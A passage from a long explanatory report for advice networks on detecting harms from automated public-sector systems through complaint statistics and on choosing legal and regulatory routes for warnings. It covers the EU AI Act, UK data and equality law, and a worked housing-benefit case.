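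They chose β = 2 because they assumed that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate for all reports. If that is right, mistakes alone cannot push a group's share of reports above twice its reference share. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and males aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. The finite-sample Z-test needed 69 and 530 reports. Raising β to 3 delayed the betting test's first alarm only to the 80th report, because the difference between young men and everyone else was so large.

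The researchers ran this test in hindsight, so they knew which side effect to look for, whereas a monitor in 2021 would have had to get the idea from doctors' case studies. They also had to estimate some reference shares by multiplying an age group's share by a sex's share, because the official data did not combine the two. The order of the reports also mattered. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the betting test raised an alarm by the hundredth report in about 80 of the runs.

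Mortgage decisions are more like benefit decisions, because applicants often cannot tell whether a refusal was fair. The second test used American mortgage applications made to three large lenders in 2019. It counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and the researchers grouped applicants by race, sex and age into 115 groups. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about which rejected applicants would report. The table shows the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm, with the true relative risk of the flagged group in brackets.

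| β | Healthy applicants report most | Everyone refused reports | Healthy applicants report least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The right-hand column is the most encouraging. In that simulation, the people with the best grounds for complaint were the least likely to complain, and one group reported 2.7 times as readily as average. The formula provides no guarantee under such conditions at β = 1.2, but the flagged groups did have a high risk. However, the data contained large disparities to find. A simulation with no disparity in refusals would better show how often unequal reporting alone causes a group to be flagged.

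The number of reports needed is more discouraging, because many networks will never receive 400 about one system, and a small increase in β can multiply the number required. Dai, Gradu and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with a low β and raising it later. They also tried a faster version of the Z-test, which has only an approximate guarantee. In the worst reporting pattern, at β = 1.6, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

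### How unequal reporting can be

Because the choice of *b* matters so much, a network needs some idea of how widely reporting varies. The best measurements come from city services rather than benefits programs.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports of damaged street trees in New York. They could not see how long a tree had been damaged before anyone reported it, so they estimated the delay from how often other people reported the same damage afterwards. Suppose a set of trees attracts 20 further reports over a combined 40 days between first report and inspection. People are reporting each tree about once every two days, so the first report probably also took about two days to arrive.

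The estimated delay in reporting a hazardous tree in poor condition was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as residents of others, even after allowing for the type of problem. Reporting tended to be faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents.

The method depends on several people independently coming across the same problem, which rarely happens with a stopped payment. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily extend to private incidents such as bed bugs in a flat. It might work for a fault that many claimants encounter separately, such as an online form that rejects a valid postcode.

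Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used reports from neighbouring areas instead of duplicate reports. A lack of reports alone does not show whether a street stayed dry or its flooding went unreported. But water spreads, so a district with no reports has probably flooded too if the districts around it have. Using reports from Hurricane Ida and two other storms in New York, they estimated that the reporting rate for white residents was on average 24 percent higher than for Black residents and 18 percent higher than for Hispanic residents.

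The model was only moderately good at predicting which districts would report later, but it did better than two simpler methods. It scored 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Its logic could still help an advice network. If nine of ten benefit offices using the same letter template produce complaints about it, the tenth probably has the problem too, and the network should ring an adviser there.

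A gap of 24 percent would make *b* = 1.25 look reasonable, while a threefold gap would make it far too low. Neither figure is an estimate of *b* for claimants, because *b* compares a group with the average and because reporting a fallen tree does not involve the fear of reporting the department that pays one's rent. Publishing the result for several values of *b* would be prudent.

Under-reporting can also hide a harmed group. If a system harms recent migrants twice as often as average, but they are half as likely to report it, their share of reports will equal their reference share and the test will not flag them. Even complete figures can mislead if they count everyone a system affects rather than only those it affects by mistake, as with the Northern Irish child benefit claimants, whose share of suspensions looked unremarkable.

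The most reliable remedy is evidence that does not depend on who complains. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines residents' reports with the city's own inspection ratings, which *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes as unbiased but sparse. The equivalent for benefits would be a random sample of decisions, which would let the department estimate its error rate, something it could not do from volunteered reports alone, however many it received. If it re-examined 200 stopped payments chosen at random and found 40 mistakes, the true error rate would probably lie between about 15 and 26 percent.

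### Campaigns and duplicates

Publicity can increase the number of reports within weeks. In New Zealand, patients had switched to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that the national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports of side effects a month before any media coverage, about 26 a month after newspaper stories, and 79 a month while television was covering the subject. The study was concerned with the nocebo effect, in which people feel symptoms because they expect them, but some of the extra reports may have described real side effects that patients had not thought worth mentioning.

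A claimant cannot imagine a stopped payment in the same way, but she can blame a system for it after seeing that system on the news. A campaign that reaches everyone equally will raise the total without changing any group's share. One on a Polish-language radio station will raise Polish speakers' share, and their *b* in the formula, so the test may flag them even if the system treats them no worse than anyone else.

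A network should therefore record the dates of campaigns and news stories along with the source of each report. It can then run the test only on unprompted reports, or restart it with a higher assumed *b* after a campaign.

Duplicate reports can also set off the alarm. One mother may tell her story to a charity, her MP and a union adviser, all of whom send it to the network. In the worked example, each copy would add 0.615, so eight copies of a single case at the start would take the total past 4.61. The test would treat all eight as new evidence, although seven would only repeat the first. Case numbers help the reader find such copies. She should link them rather than delete them, because capture-recapture depends on the overlap between organisations.

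What counts as a duplicate is not always obvious. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked the notes that three AI scribes (transcription tools for doctors) wrote from 142 medical consultations. They verified 618 errors, but many described the same mistake. One way of merging them left about 265 distinct errors, while another left between 352 and 529.

### Grouping free-text reports

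Before a network can count reports, someone has to decide which ones describe the same problem. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step with 467 written comments from doctors who used an AI scribe at a large American hospital system.

Their software first turned each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings had similar numbers. A second program grouped the comments with similar numbers, and the researchers read each group and named it. The first attempt put 148 comments into a category for noise, although many of them clearly described safety problems. The researchers then removed 77 comments that had nothing to do with safety, such as one-word praise, and ran the grouping again, which gave clearer results. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about medication, including wrong names and doses.

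The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. It seems to have come mainly from one specialist who commented a great deal, so it may not mean that the scribe had trouble with sleep disorders. When the researchers limited each doctor to ten comments, a smaller sleep group still appeared. In an advice network, a similar group might come from one adviser in Leeds who sends in every housing case she sees. The reader should check how many different people and organisations reported a theme before calling it a trend.

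Only 55 of the 470 doctors wrote any comments, and they did so for 0.93 percent of consultations. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 31.3 percent of the notes they checked. The two studies covered different consultations and perhaps different products, so the gap does not show exactly how many errors went unreported, but it makes it hard to believe that a consultation without a comment usually had a faultless note.

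The 31.3 percent also depends on how strictly the supposed errors were checked. Fox and colleagues asked AI models to reject any supposed error that they could reasonably dispute. With a more lenient instruction, the share that passed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent in the sample they re-examined. A network must also choose how strict to be when it decides whether a late letter counts as harm. It should write down its standard before it starts counting and keep to it when comparing one month with the next.

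In the hospital study, a language model described the groups much as the researchers had. It did less well when they gave it all the comments at once without filtering. A company that makes another medical scribe went further and linked each comment to an investigation. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that staff sorted 107 entries by outcome, including faults they had repaired and cases where the software had worked as intended but the doctor had expected something else. A network that did this would learn how many of its reports were mistaken, and could use that number when choosing *b*.

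### A theme that grows

Comparing groups does not help when a system harms everyone equally. The network can instead compare a theme's current share of reports with its past share, using the same kind of test.

Suppose 2 percent of calls to an advice line last year were about stopped payments, and the charity wants to know whether the share has more than doubled. It keeps a running total, adding ln 1.96, or 0.673, for each call about stopped payments and subtracting 0.041 for every other call. With one theme and a false-alarm limit of 10 percent, the alarm sounds when the total reaches ln 10, or 2.30. If the true share has risen to 8 percent, this takes about 140 calls on average, about 11 of them about stopped payments. Monitoring twenty themes would take about 325 calls. This works only if last year's share comes from enough calls to be reliable and the charity has not since advertised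 the line to people with stopped payments.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied such a test to 137,154 posts on an online forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using the chatbot for therapy began to increase after May 2024. When the researchers replayed the data, they found that their test could have raised an alarm on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

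The result depended on how the software had grouped the posts. Categories learned from posts in early 2023 never produced an alarm, because they described later posts about therapy poorly. Changing the number of themes tested usually moved the alarm by only a few weeks. A network should therefore review its list of codes regularly, since even a perfect test may find nothing if the category is outdated.

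The same study shows that a theme's share of complaints can be much larger than its share of use. Emotional attachment or support featured in at least 30.5 percent of the forum's complaints about the release of GPT-5 but, according to OpenAI's researchers, in only about 2 percent of ChatGPT messages. People complain more about what matters to them, so complaints are useful for judging how important a problem is but not how often it occurs.

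### When a few cases are enough

A test of shares is unnecessary if the cases themselves show what went wrong. One correctly documented case like the cleaner's proves that the rule is wrong for everyone with the same pay dates, and the network then needs to find out how many such people there are. Waiting for 65 reports would only add to the losses.

The domestic violence charities that mySociety describes are a less clear-cut example. Their 20 reports, one from each charity, were far too few to estimate a rate, but the problem was recognisable without one.

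The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which analyses drug safety reports from around the world, similarly gives priority to series of informative case reports as well as to unusual counts, according to *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase*. Three of the concerns it found about medicines for children later appeared in the product information. A detailed case can include the dose, the timing and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug. The equivalent details for a benefit claim would be the letter, the pay dates and the entry in the file.

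People may see a common cause in cases that merely resemble each other. This is more likely if someone has asked 500 organisations whether they have seen anything similar, since 20 of them may well find a case that fits. The best safeguard is to use the supposed cause to predict who else will have the problem and who will not, then check both groups, as with the tenants of different landlords. Two or three correct predictions can be more convincing than another fifty reports.

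Counting cases can reveal faults that no single case shows. If a fraud model picks disabled claimants for checks twice as often as others, neither a claimant nor her adviser can see this in one file. They need either many reports to compare with the share of disabled people among all claimants, or the department's own figures.

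## Choosing where to take a warning

In the invented housing case, the network can prove from two files that a program wrongly stopped payments, but only the department can switch the program off. Several outside bodies can order or persuade the department to do so. They differ in what they accept as proof, and some don't have to answer a warning.

### The main routes

The table uses British bodies as examples, except in the row on AI regulators. The UK has no AI regulator, so that row describes the national authorities that enforce the EU AI Act. The times are approximate unless a law sets them.

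| Route | Who may use it | Evidence it wants | Must it reply? | Usual time | Strongest correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison forum | Organisations the public body invites | Several similar cases, without names | Only by custom | Weeks to months | New guidance, or a changed rule or process |
| Complaints office | The person affected, or someone she authorises | Letters, dates and losses | Yes, under its own published standards | Weeks | Usually one case repaired |
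| Ombudsman | The person affected, after complaining to the public body | Bad administration that caused an injustice | Yes, with reasons if it declines | Months, sometimes over a year | Recommended redress for everyone affected |
| Public auditor | Anyone may write, but the auditor chooses its subjects | Large sums, weak controls, figures that don't add up | No duty to investigate | Half a year or more | Published findings and recommendations |
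| Data protection authority | The person whose data it is, or a charity she authorises | Wrong or misused data, and the public body's answer | Progress or outcome within three months | Months | An order to stop using the data |
| Equality body | Anyone may write, but the body chooses its cases | Figures that compare groups, or a missing equality assessment | Usually not | Months to years | A binding notice or a court order |
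| AI regulator (EU) | Any person or organisation | Signs of a breach of the AI Act | No stated duty | Largely untested | An order to repair or withdraw the system |
| Parliamentary committee | Anyone may send evidence | Clear cases and a question for the minister | Not to the sender | Weeks for a letter, months for an inquiry | A public promise, with later questions about it |
| Court | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Documents that show an error of law | Yes, the public body must answer the claim | Often a year or more | An order that cancels decisions or declares the system unlawful |
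| Press | Anyone | Documents, and people willing to speak | No | Days to months | None directly |

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman accepts complaints about central government departments only through an MP, and normally only after the department's own complaints procedure is complete. It can recommend redress for people who never complained, so it is one of the few routes to a review of past cases. But ministers can refuse, as they did in December 2024 after the ombudsman recommended compensation for women given poor notice of a rise in their pension age. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman takes complaints about councils directly and can also look into the cases of other people it comes across.

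An auditor may ignore a charity's letter, but it has a legal right to see the department's records. Because of that right, people outside HMRC can now compare calls with enquiries week by week. A committee has less access but works faster. After the chair of the Treasury Committee wrote to HMRC about child benefit, HMRC had to explain its figures in public and then correct them.

Courts have the most power and the strictest deadlines. A claim for judicial review, which tests whether a public body acted lawfully, must reach the court promptly and within three months of the decision. The claimant's lawyer normally first sends a letter before claim, which gives the public body 14 days to answer. This letter costs far less than a trial, and it reaches the department's lawyers, who may see a problem that the complaints office missed. A benefit recipient's appeal to a tribunal is a separate process,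 which can restore her payment but does not oblige the department to change anyone else's.

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists such systems, including AI that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits. A database match like HMRC's would probably fall outside the Act even in an EU country, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people.

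*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk duties. The table gives the resulting dates for Annex III systems.

| Article | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Public bodies and other deployers monitor the system and suspend it if it is dangerous | 2 December 2027 |
| 72 | Suppliers monitor their systems after sale | 2 August 2026 |
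| 73 | Suppliers report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| 77 | Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents | 2 August 2026 |
| 85 | Anyone can complain to the national authority | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | People can ask for an explanation of a decision | 2 August 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, an annotated edition of the text, also gives the later date for deployers, and the institute's *Article 73* gives the earlier date for incident reports.

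Articles 72, 73 and 86 apply from August 2026, but they will be of limited use at first. They concern high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A lawyer could argue that the articles bind suppliers and public bodies before then, but it would be unwise to build a client's case on that.

Public authorities have even longer to comply when a high-risk system is already in use. If a supplier or public body puts the system into service before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards, the authority using it has until 2 August 2030. The same grace period covers further copies of the product. So a city could buy a risk score in 2029 that another city first used in 2026 and, if the design is unchanged, still have until August 2030 to comply.

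### How the EU duties would work in practice

Article 26 will probably be the most useful to frontline organisations. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a public body must monitor its system according to the supplier's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the national authority and suspend the system. A well-documented letter from a charity could provide that reason without a ruling from a regulator. However, because monitoring follows the supplier's instructions, it may cover error rates in detail but miss effects on people, such as rent arrears.

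The public body must also tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A caseworker may not learn of a harm until after that, so a network should ask early for the logs to be preserved.

Suppliers are mainly responsible for reporting incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a supplier must report a serious incident within 15 days of the supplier or deployer becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so unlawful discrimination by a benefit system could qualify. The national authority must then tell the bodies that protect those rights, and take appropriate measures within seven days. A public body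 that finds a serious incident must tell the supplier "immediately", which the Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to Freshfields. The Commission announced that draft in September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025).

These time limits depend on when the supplier or public body learned of the problem, so a dated letter from a charity makes it harder for either to claim later that it did not know.

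Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the EU's definition covers harm that has happened but not near misses. A false sentence that a social worker deletes from a draft would therefore not count, however often it happened. They also ask whether the same failure, repeated many times, is one incident or many. A regulator could receive one report or fourteen thousand about a fault like the one in the child benefit checks, depending on the answer. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. This is a good reason for suppliers to include outside reports in their monitoring under Article 72. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for suppliers' monitoring plans, so frontline organisations have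 some time to ask for this.

Article 77 helps charities indirectly, because they can take their cases to a body that has powers they lack. An equality body or data protection authority can ask the national AI authority for any document the Act requires, if it needs the document for its own work. The AI authority must obtain the document from the supplier or public body if necessary. If the documents do not settle whether the system breaches fundamental rights, either body can ask for a technical test. The Omnibus sends these requests through the AI authority, which could slow them down, although equality bodies and data protection authorities keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

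Anyone can complain under Article 85, whether or not they are a victim. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority must take complaints "into account" in its work, but it does not have to investigate each one or give reasons. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the Act provides more limited rights than data protection law. The European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms that existing remedies remain available alongside the new complaint.

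A complainant also has to find the right authority. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose supplier also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms. Its online complaint form does not allow anonymous complaints, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. If a council uses a chatbot that a company built on its own model, a complaint about the company would normally go to the AI Office and one about the council to the national authority. The AI Office can pass a complaint on if the complainant consents.

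Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 86*). National or EU law can also make exceptions. Even so, a letter that names the system would spare an adviser much of the investigation that benefit cases now require.

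For now, EU claimants will usually do better with data protection and equality law. Member states had until June 2026 to implement two directives that set minimum standards for equality bodies, including the bodies' right to act in court proceedings.

### UK law after the 2025 Act

Britain has no general AI law, so a warning about a public body's system has to be based on other legal duties. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed two of them.

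The first change weakened a protection in data protection law, which used to forbid significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, apart from a few exceptions. Since 5 February 2026 organisations have generally been allowed to make such decisions, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide a human review on request. These safeguards do not apply if a member of staff was meaningfully involved in the decision. HMRC insisted that staff took every decision to suspend child benefit, so a parent relying on the safeguards would have had to prove that the staff's involvement was only nominal.

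The second change is more useful to advisers. Since 19 June 2026 every organisation that handles personal data has had to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days and report the outcome without undue delay. Such a complaint can cover the false end dates in the housing case, because the law requires personal data to be accurate. If the department's answer is poor, the client can go to the ICO, which the Act replaces with a new Information Commission. A charity can bring the complaint for people who authorise it, but not in its own name. The regulator can order public bodies to stop using data, though since 2022 it has mostly reprimanded them publicly rather than fining them.

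Warnings about group harms fit best under the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. The duty requires public bodies in Great Britain to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality, and it continues after a system goes live. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached it by never checking its facial recognition software for bias. But a department that has properly considered a system's effects can still go ahead, even if the results are unequal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can assess whether a body has complied and issue a binding notice, but it takes up few cases. Figures like those in the DWP's own fairness assessment would give it a better starting point than a set of complaints.

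Northern Ireland has a separate equality duty that is more favourable to complainants. If someone directly affected complains that a public body has breached its equality scheme, the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland must either investigate or give reasons for not doing so.

### The United States, Australia and India

US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its minimum practices for high-impact AI include testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. According to OMB, when such a system performs badly, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it complies, and must abandon the system if it cannot properly reduce the risk. As written, this duty is stronger than any in UK law.

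Its weaknesses are in the definition and the enforcement. ML Strategies lists access to housing, employment and other programs among the areas it covers. But Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes wording that limits coverage to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for the decision. An agency could try to escape the requirements by arguing that a fraud flag is only one of several things its investigators consider. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies rather than a statute, and does not itself give a claimant a right to sue. It also does not bind the states, which run much of the American benefits system. The General Services Administration told FedScoop that it had not needed to end any AI use for non-compliance, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether any should have ended.

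Agencies can also waive the requirements, but they must report waivers to the budget office and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Advocates should read these notices because a waiver identifies a system that the agency considers high-impact and has not brought up to standard.

In Australia, *Statement 38* of the Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard requires federal agencies to monitor AI for unintended consequences. This typically includes giving people ways to report problems or contest outcomes, considering anonymous channels, analysing data for recurring harms and checking whether some groups are missing from the system's users. That last check would have shown Barcelona's employment service that older job seekers were missing. The statement leaves this work to the agency and provides no outside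 body to check it. A charity that gets no answer can write to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can investigate without a formal complaint.

India has guidelines rather than binding rules. Avani Kapur and Sidharth Santhosh explain in India Development Review that the national AI Governance Guidelines recommend a mechanism for reporting AI incidents, accessible grievance channels and records that allow later review. Kapur and Santhosh want departments to track how often officials overturn decisions and how long it takes to restore a benefit, instead of counting only closed grievances.

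Between 2014 and 2019, the Indian state of Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food-security cards without individual notice. A data-matching platform called Samagra Vedika was responsible for only some of these cancellations. A family that isn't notified can hardly file a grievance in time. A court eventually ordered the state to recheck applications, and by July 2022 officials had approved 15,471 of the 205,734 they had processed. An organisation in India will therefore often have to use both the courts and the Right to Information Act, which normally gives a public authority 30 days to answer a request.

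### Super-complaints and the duty to reply

Some UK regulators must answer a warning if it comes from an eligible organisation. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a consumer body designated by ministers can submit a *super-complaint* that a feature of a market is, or appears to be, significantly harming consumers. The competition regulator must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. Parliament later created similar procedures for financial services, payment systems, policing and online safety, the last of which took effect at the end of 2025.

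Only the policing version clearly covers AI that a public body uses on people. Designated organisations can complain about any feature of policing in England and Wales that seems to cause the public significant harm. Such features could include facial recognition or risk scores. None of the procedures covers benefit decisions by the DWP, tax and child benefit checks by HMRC, immigration records at the Home Office or a council's case notes.

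A super-complaint about police data sharing shows what a duty to reply can achieve. In December 2018 Liberty, a civil rights group, and Southall Black Sisters, which supports women facing violence, complained about police passing crime victims' details to immigration enforcement. They argued that victims were afraid to call the police. The police inspectorate, the complaints watchdog and the College of Policing had to take up the complaint. Two years later they concluded that the practice was harming the public. They told forces that, until the Home Office had reviewed the policy, they should stop sharing the details of domestic abuse victims whose immigration status was only in doubt. The Home Office finished its review in December 2021 and decided to continue data sharing with some new protections.

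The duty to reply therefore led to an official investigation and a public finding, which the two groups could not have obtained with an ordinary letter. It did not lead to the full correction they wanted, because the Home Office had the final say and was not bound by the finding. The policing procedure also has no 90-day limit. The consumer group Which? complained to the payments regulator about bank transfer fraud in September 2016 and had its answer by December, though compulsory refunds for victims did not begin until October 2024.

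A right to make super-complaints about benefits and tax would suit a network like CPAG's, which already has the cases and the legal knowledge. A regulator could reasonably object that it would have to assign staff to other people's priorities. Parliament has dealt with this elsewhere by limiting the right to designated bodies and requiring evidence of significant harm, and there is no obvious reason these limits would not work here.

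### Which route to take first

A client's own deadline comes first. A UK benefit claimant normally has one month to ask the department to reconsider a decision and, if that fails, another month to appeal. The network may need longer to find out which system caused the harm, so advisers should challenge each decision without waiting to learn the cause. Negotiations about the system do not extend the deadline for an individual appeal.

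The choice also depends on whether the system is still harming people. If it will stop another batch of payments next Friday, a six-month inquiry would come too late to help those families, but a phone call to a senior official might help. If the harm has ended and only repayment remains, an ombudsman's slower investigation may be worth the wait.

The number of people affected determines how much correction to ask for. An appeal is enough for one officer's mistake. If the rule itself is faulty, the network needs a route that can change it and reach people who have not complained, such as the department's policy staff, a committee, an ombudsman or a court.

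Each route also needs a different strength of proof. Two files with the same false entry can support a lawyer's letter. A statistical alarm usually isn't enough for one, because the department may reply that one group is more willing to report problems, but it can justify asking the department for its own error rates or asking an equality body to obtain them. Officials who disprove an overstated first allegation will give less attention to the second.

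Some routes can reveal a client's identity, a risk that the network does not bear. A court hearing is usually public, though a judge can withhold a name. A complaint to a data protection authority normally requires the department to know whose data is at issue. People whose right to live in the country depends on the same department may prefer a route that uses only anonymous cases, such as a liaison forum or an organisation's evidence to a committee. The client should choose, once someone has explained what each route would reveal about her.

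These considerations favour the least demanding route that can stop the harm before more people suffer it. While waiting for an answer, the network can prepare a stronger route, so that a refusal causes a delay of days instead of months.

### The five housing letters, continued

Suppose the letters in the housing case are dated 6 May and British time limits apply. In May, before they know about the landlord file, the advisers ask for all five decisions to be reconsidered. By 15 June the network has the two clients' files, and the housing association has confirmed that it sent correct data under new tenancy numbers, so the program is at fault.

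The association adds that it is renumbering the tenancies of 300 households that receive housing support at the end of each month, and has done so three times since March. As many as 900 households may have lost money or be about to lose it. The next batch will add another 300 on 30 June.

The network can get the quickest correction from the association, without involving the department. It asks the association to postpone the June batch, and the association has good reason to agree, because otherwise its own tenants will fall behind with the rent. The network also asks it not to evict anyone over arrears that the program has caused. If the association agrees, nobody new will be harmed while the network negotiates, unless another landlord is renumbering too.

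| Date | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Letter to the senior official responsible, with a copy to the liaison contact | Asks the department to stop automatic cancellations, count the households affected and repay them, with a reply by 26 June |
| 16 June | Data protection complaints for the two clients whose files contain the false entry | The department must acknowledge them by mid-July |
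| 29 June | If the department refuses or stays silent, a letter before claim, and a written question through an MP | The lawyer's letter gives the department until 13 July, and the question asks for the total number |
| 14 July | Decision on going to court, and on approaching a journalist | Leaves three weeks before the limit for judicial review in early August |

If the association cannot postpone the batch, the network should send the letter before claim on 16 June instead of waiting until 29 June, and ask the department to treat it as urgent, because 300 households could lose their support in the meantime.

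The network decides against several routes for now. An equality body would have little to examine, because a 58-year-old tenant received the same letter as younger tenants and nothing else suggests that the match singles out a group. An auditor would take too long to prevent the next batch, though it might later examine why the department let the program stop payments without a review. The ombudsman would want the complaints procedure to finish first, but will become important if the department fixes the rule and refuses to review past cases.

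The plan would also change if the network had only the five letters and no files. A letter before claim would be premature. The network could still write to the department on the same day, but it should ask why the payments stopped rather than allege a faulty match.

### Quiet liaison or public pressure

Quiet liaison has the advantages of speed and candour. An official who can admit a mistake without reading about it in a newspaper has less reason to defend it. Correcting guidance or a letter may need only the agreement of the team that wrote it, and advisers who meet that team regularly know whom to ask. In 2025, CPAG got the DWP to correct guidance this way within months. Clients also stay anonymous, and the network avoids reports prompted by publicity.

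Liaison has also tended to produce small changes and leave large ones alone. Advisers had some influence on HMRC's new child benefit form, for example, but none on its deadline. A department can cite meetings as evidence of consultation even if nothing comes of them, as Pandey and Saxena found in American cities. An organisation that depends on the department for funding, or values its access to officials, may also wait too long before it complains openly.

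Public pressure is better suited to cases where a department denies the harm or would find it expensive to correct. It makes delay more damaging for the department, and it reaches ministers who may never have heard of the liaison forum. It is unclear how much publicity contributed to halting the child benefit checks, but months of correspondence would have come too late for the families due to receive letters in November.

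Lawsuits and press coverage have drawbacks. A department facing a lawsuit may tell its staff to discuss the subject only through lawyers, which can cut off the contacts advisers use to fix individual cases. Journalists need people who will talk, and a parent who has agreed to one interview may not be ready for what strangers write about her. A public accusation can also be wrong, as Foxglove's might have been if it had gone public about the DWP's fraud algorithm before investigating it.

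The fear that litigation will end officials' cooperation may be exaggerated. CPAG has won test cases against the DWP and has continued to meet its officials. A smaller charity might not get the same treatment, because CPAG's expertise is useful to the department. Smaller groups can divide the work, with one attending the forum while another, with its own clients and lawyers, prepares a claim.

Quiet liaison is usually the right first step when the department accepts the facts and no further payments are about to stop, as long as the network sets a deadline for an answer and keeps a written record. If officials dispute clear evidence or miss the deadline, staying silent mainly protects the department. The network can still tell its contacts what it plans to publish and let them correct errors. This gives officials less reason to feel ambushed and another chance to stop the system before the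 story appears.

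## Turning a warning into a correction inside the public body

The network's letter about the housing payments reaches the department on 16 June, addressed to the senior official responsible. She cannot correct the program herself. Someone has to log the letter and connect it with complaints that claimants have already made. Someone also has to request a change, pay the supplier to make it and, in the meantime, stop the automatic cancellations. If these jobs belong to five different people, any of them can hold up the response.

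### A complaint about a Dutch welfare tool

De Troya and colleagues studied this route in an unnamed Dutch city. Its caseworkers use Avola, a rule engine built by a contractor called Bizzomate, to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The eight participants were four city employees, two researchers who work for municipal ombudsmen, and two people from civil society organisations. Six attended one of two three-hour workshops, where they corrected and extended a printed map of the people and procedures around the tool.

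The researchers used these maps in a safety analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, whose methods come from industries such as aviation and energy. It treats accidents as failures of control and feedback. For example, a house can overheat even when the boiler and thermometer both work, if nobody connected the thermometer to the boiler's switch. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a wrongly refused benefit. They then map who controls what and what feedback they receive, list the actions that would be dangerous to take or to omit, and work out how each could lead to a loss.

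In one scenario, a claimant complains about a wrong refusal. Her caseworker deals with the complaint, but nobody compares it with others, so nobody notices that the tool keeps making the same error. The city never requests a change, the developer doesn't correct the tool, and the next claimant gets the same wrong result.

The researchers found evidence for only some of these links.

| Link | Basis |
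|---|---|
| The complaint goes to the caseworker responsible | Observed: an interview with a city employee |
| The city shares incident reports with Bizzomate | Observed: the city's impact assessment, though the contents of the reports are unclear |
| The city does not track error metrics | Observed: the same assessment |
| Staff handle complaints singly and never analyse them together | Inferred: the researchers call it possible |
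| Nobody requests a change | Inferred from the lack of pooled analysis |
| The developer does not correct the tool | Inferred from the lack of a request |

The impact assessment included a question about how the city measured the tool's errors. The city answered that errors happen but that the problem was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". This is hard to accept because the city was not counting errors. If Avola handled 10,000 applications a year and got one in 200 wrong, the errors would look marginal to any one caseworker but would affect 50 households. Citing a city employee, the researchers attribute the thin answer to a lack of expertise or resources. Bizzomate may also have tested the tool more thoroughly than the document records.

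The interview questions refer to other gaps in the assessment, including the lack of a procedure for managing changes. These gaps make the inferred links more plausible, but the study identifies no claimant who lost money in this way, and the researchers did not interview the developer.

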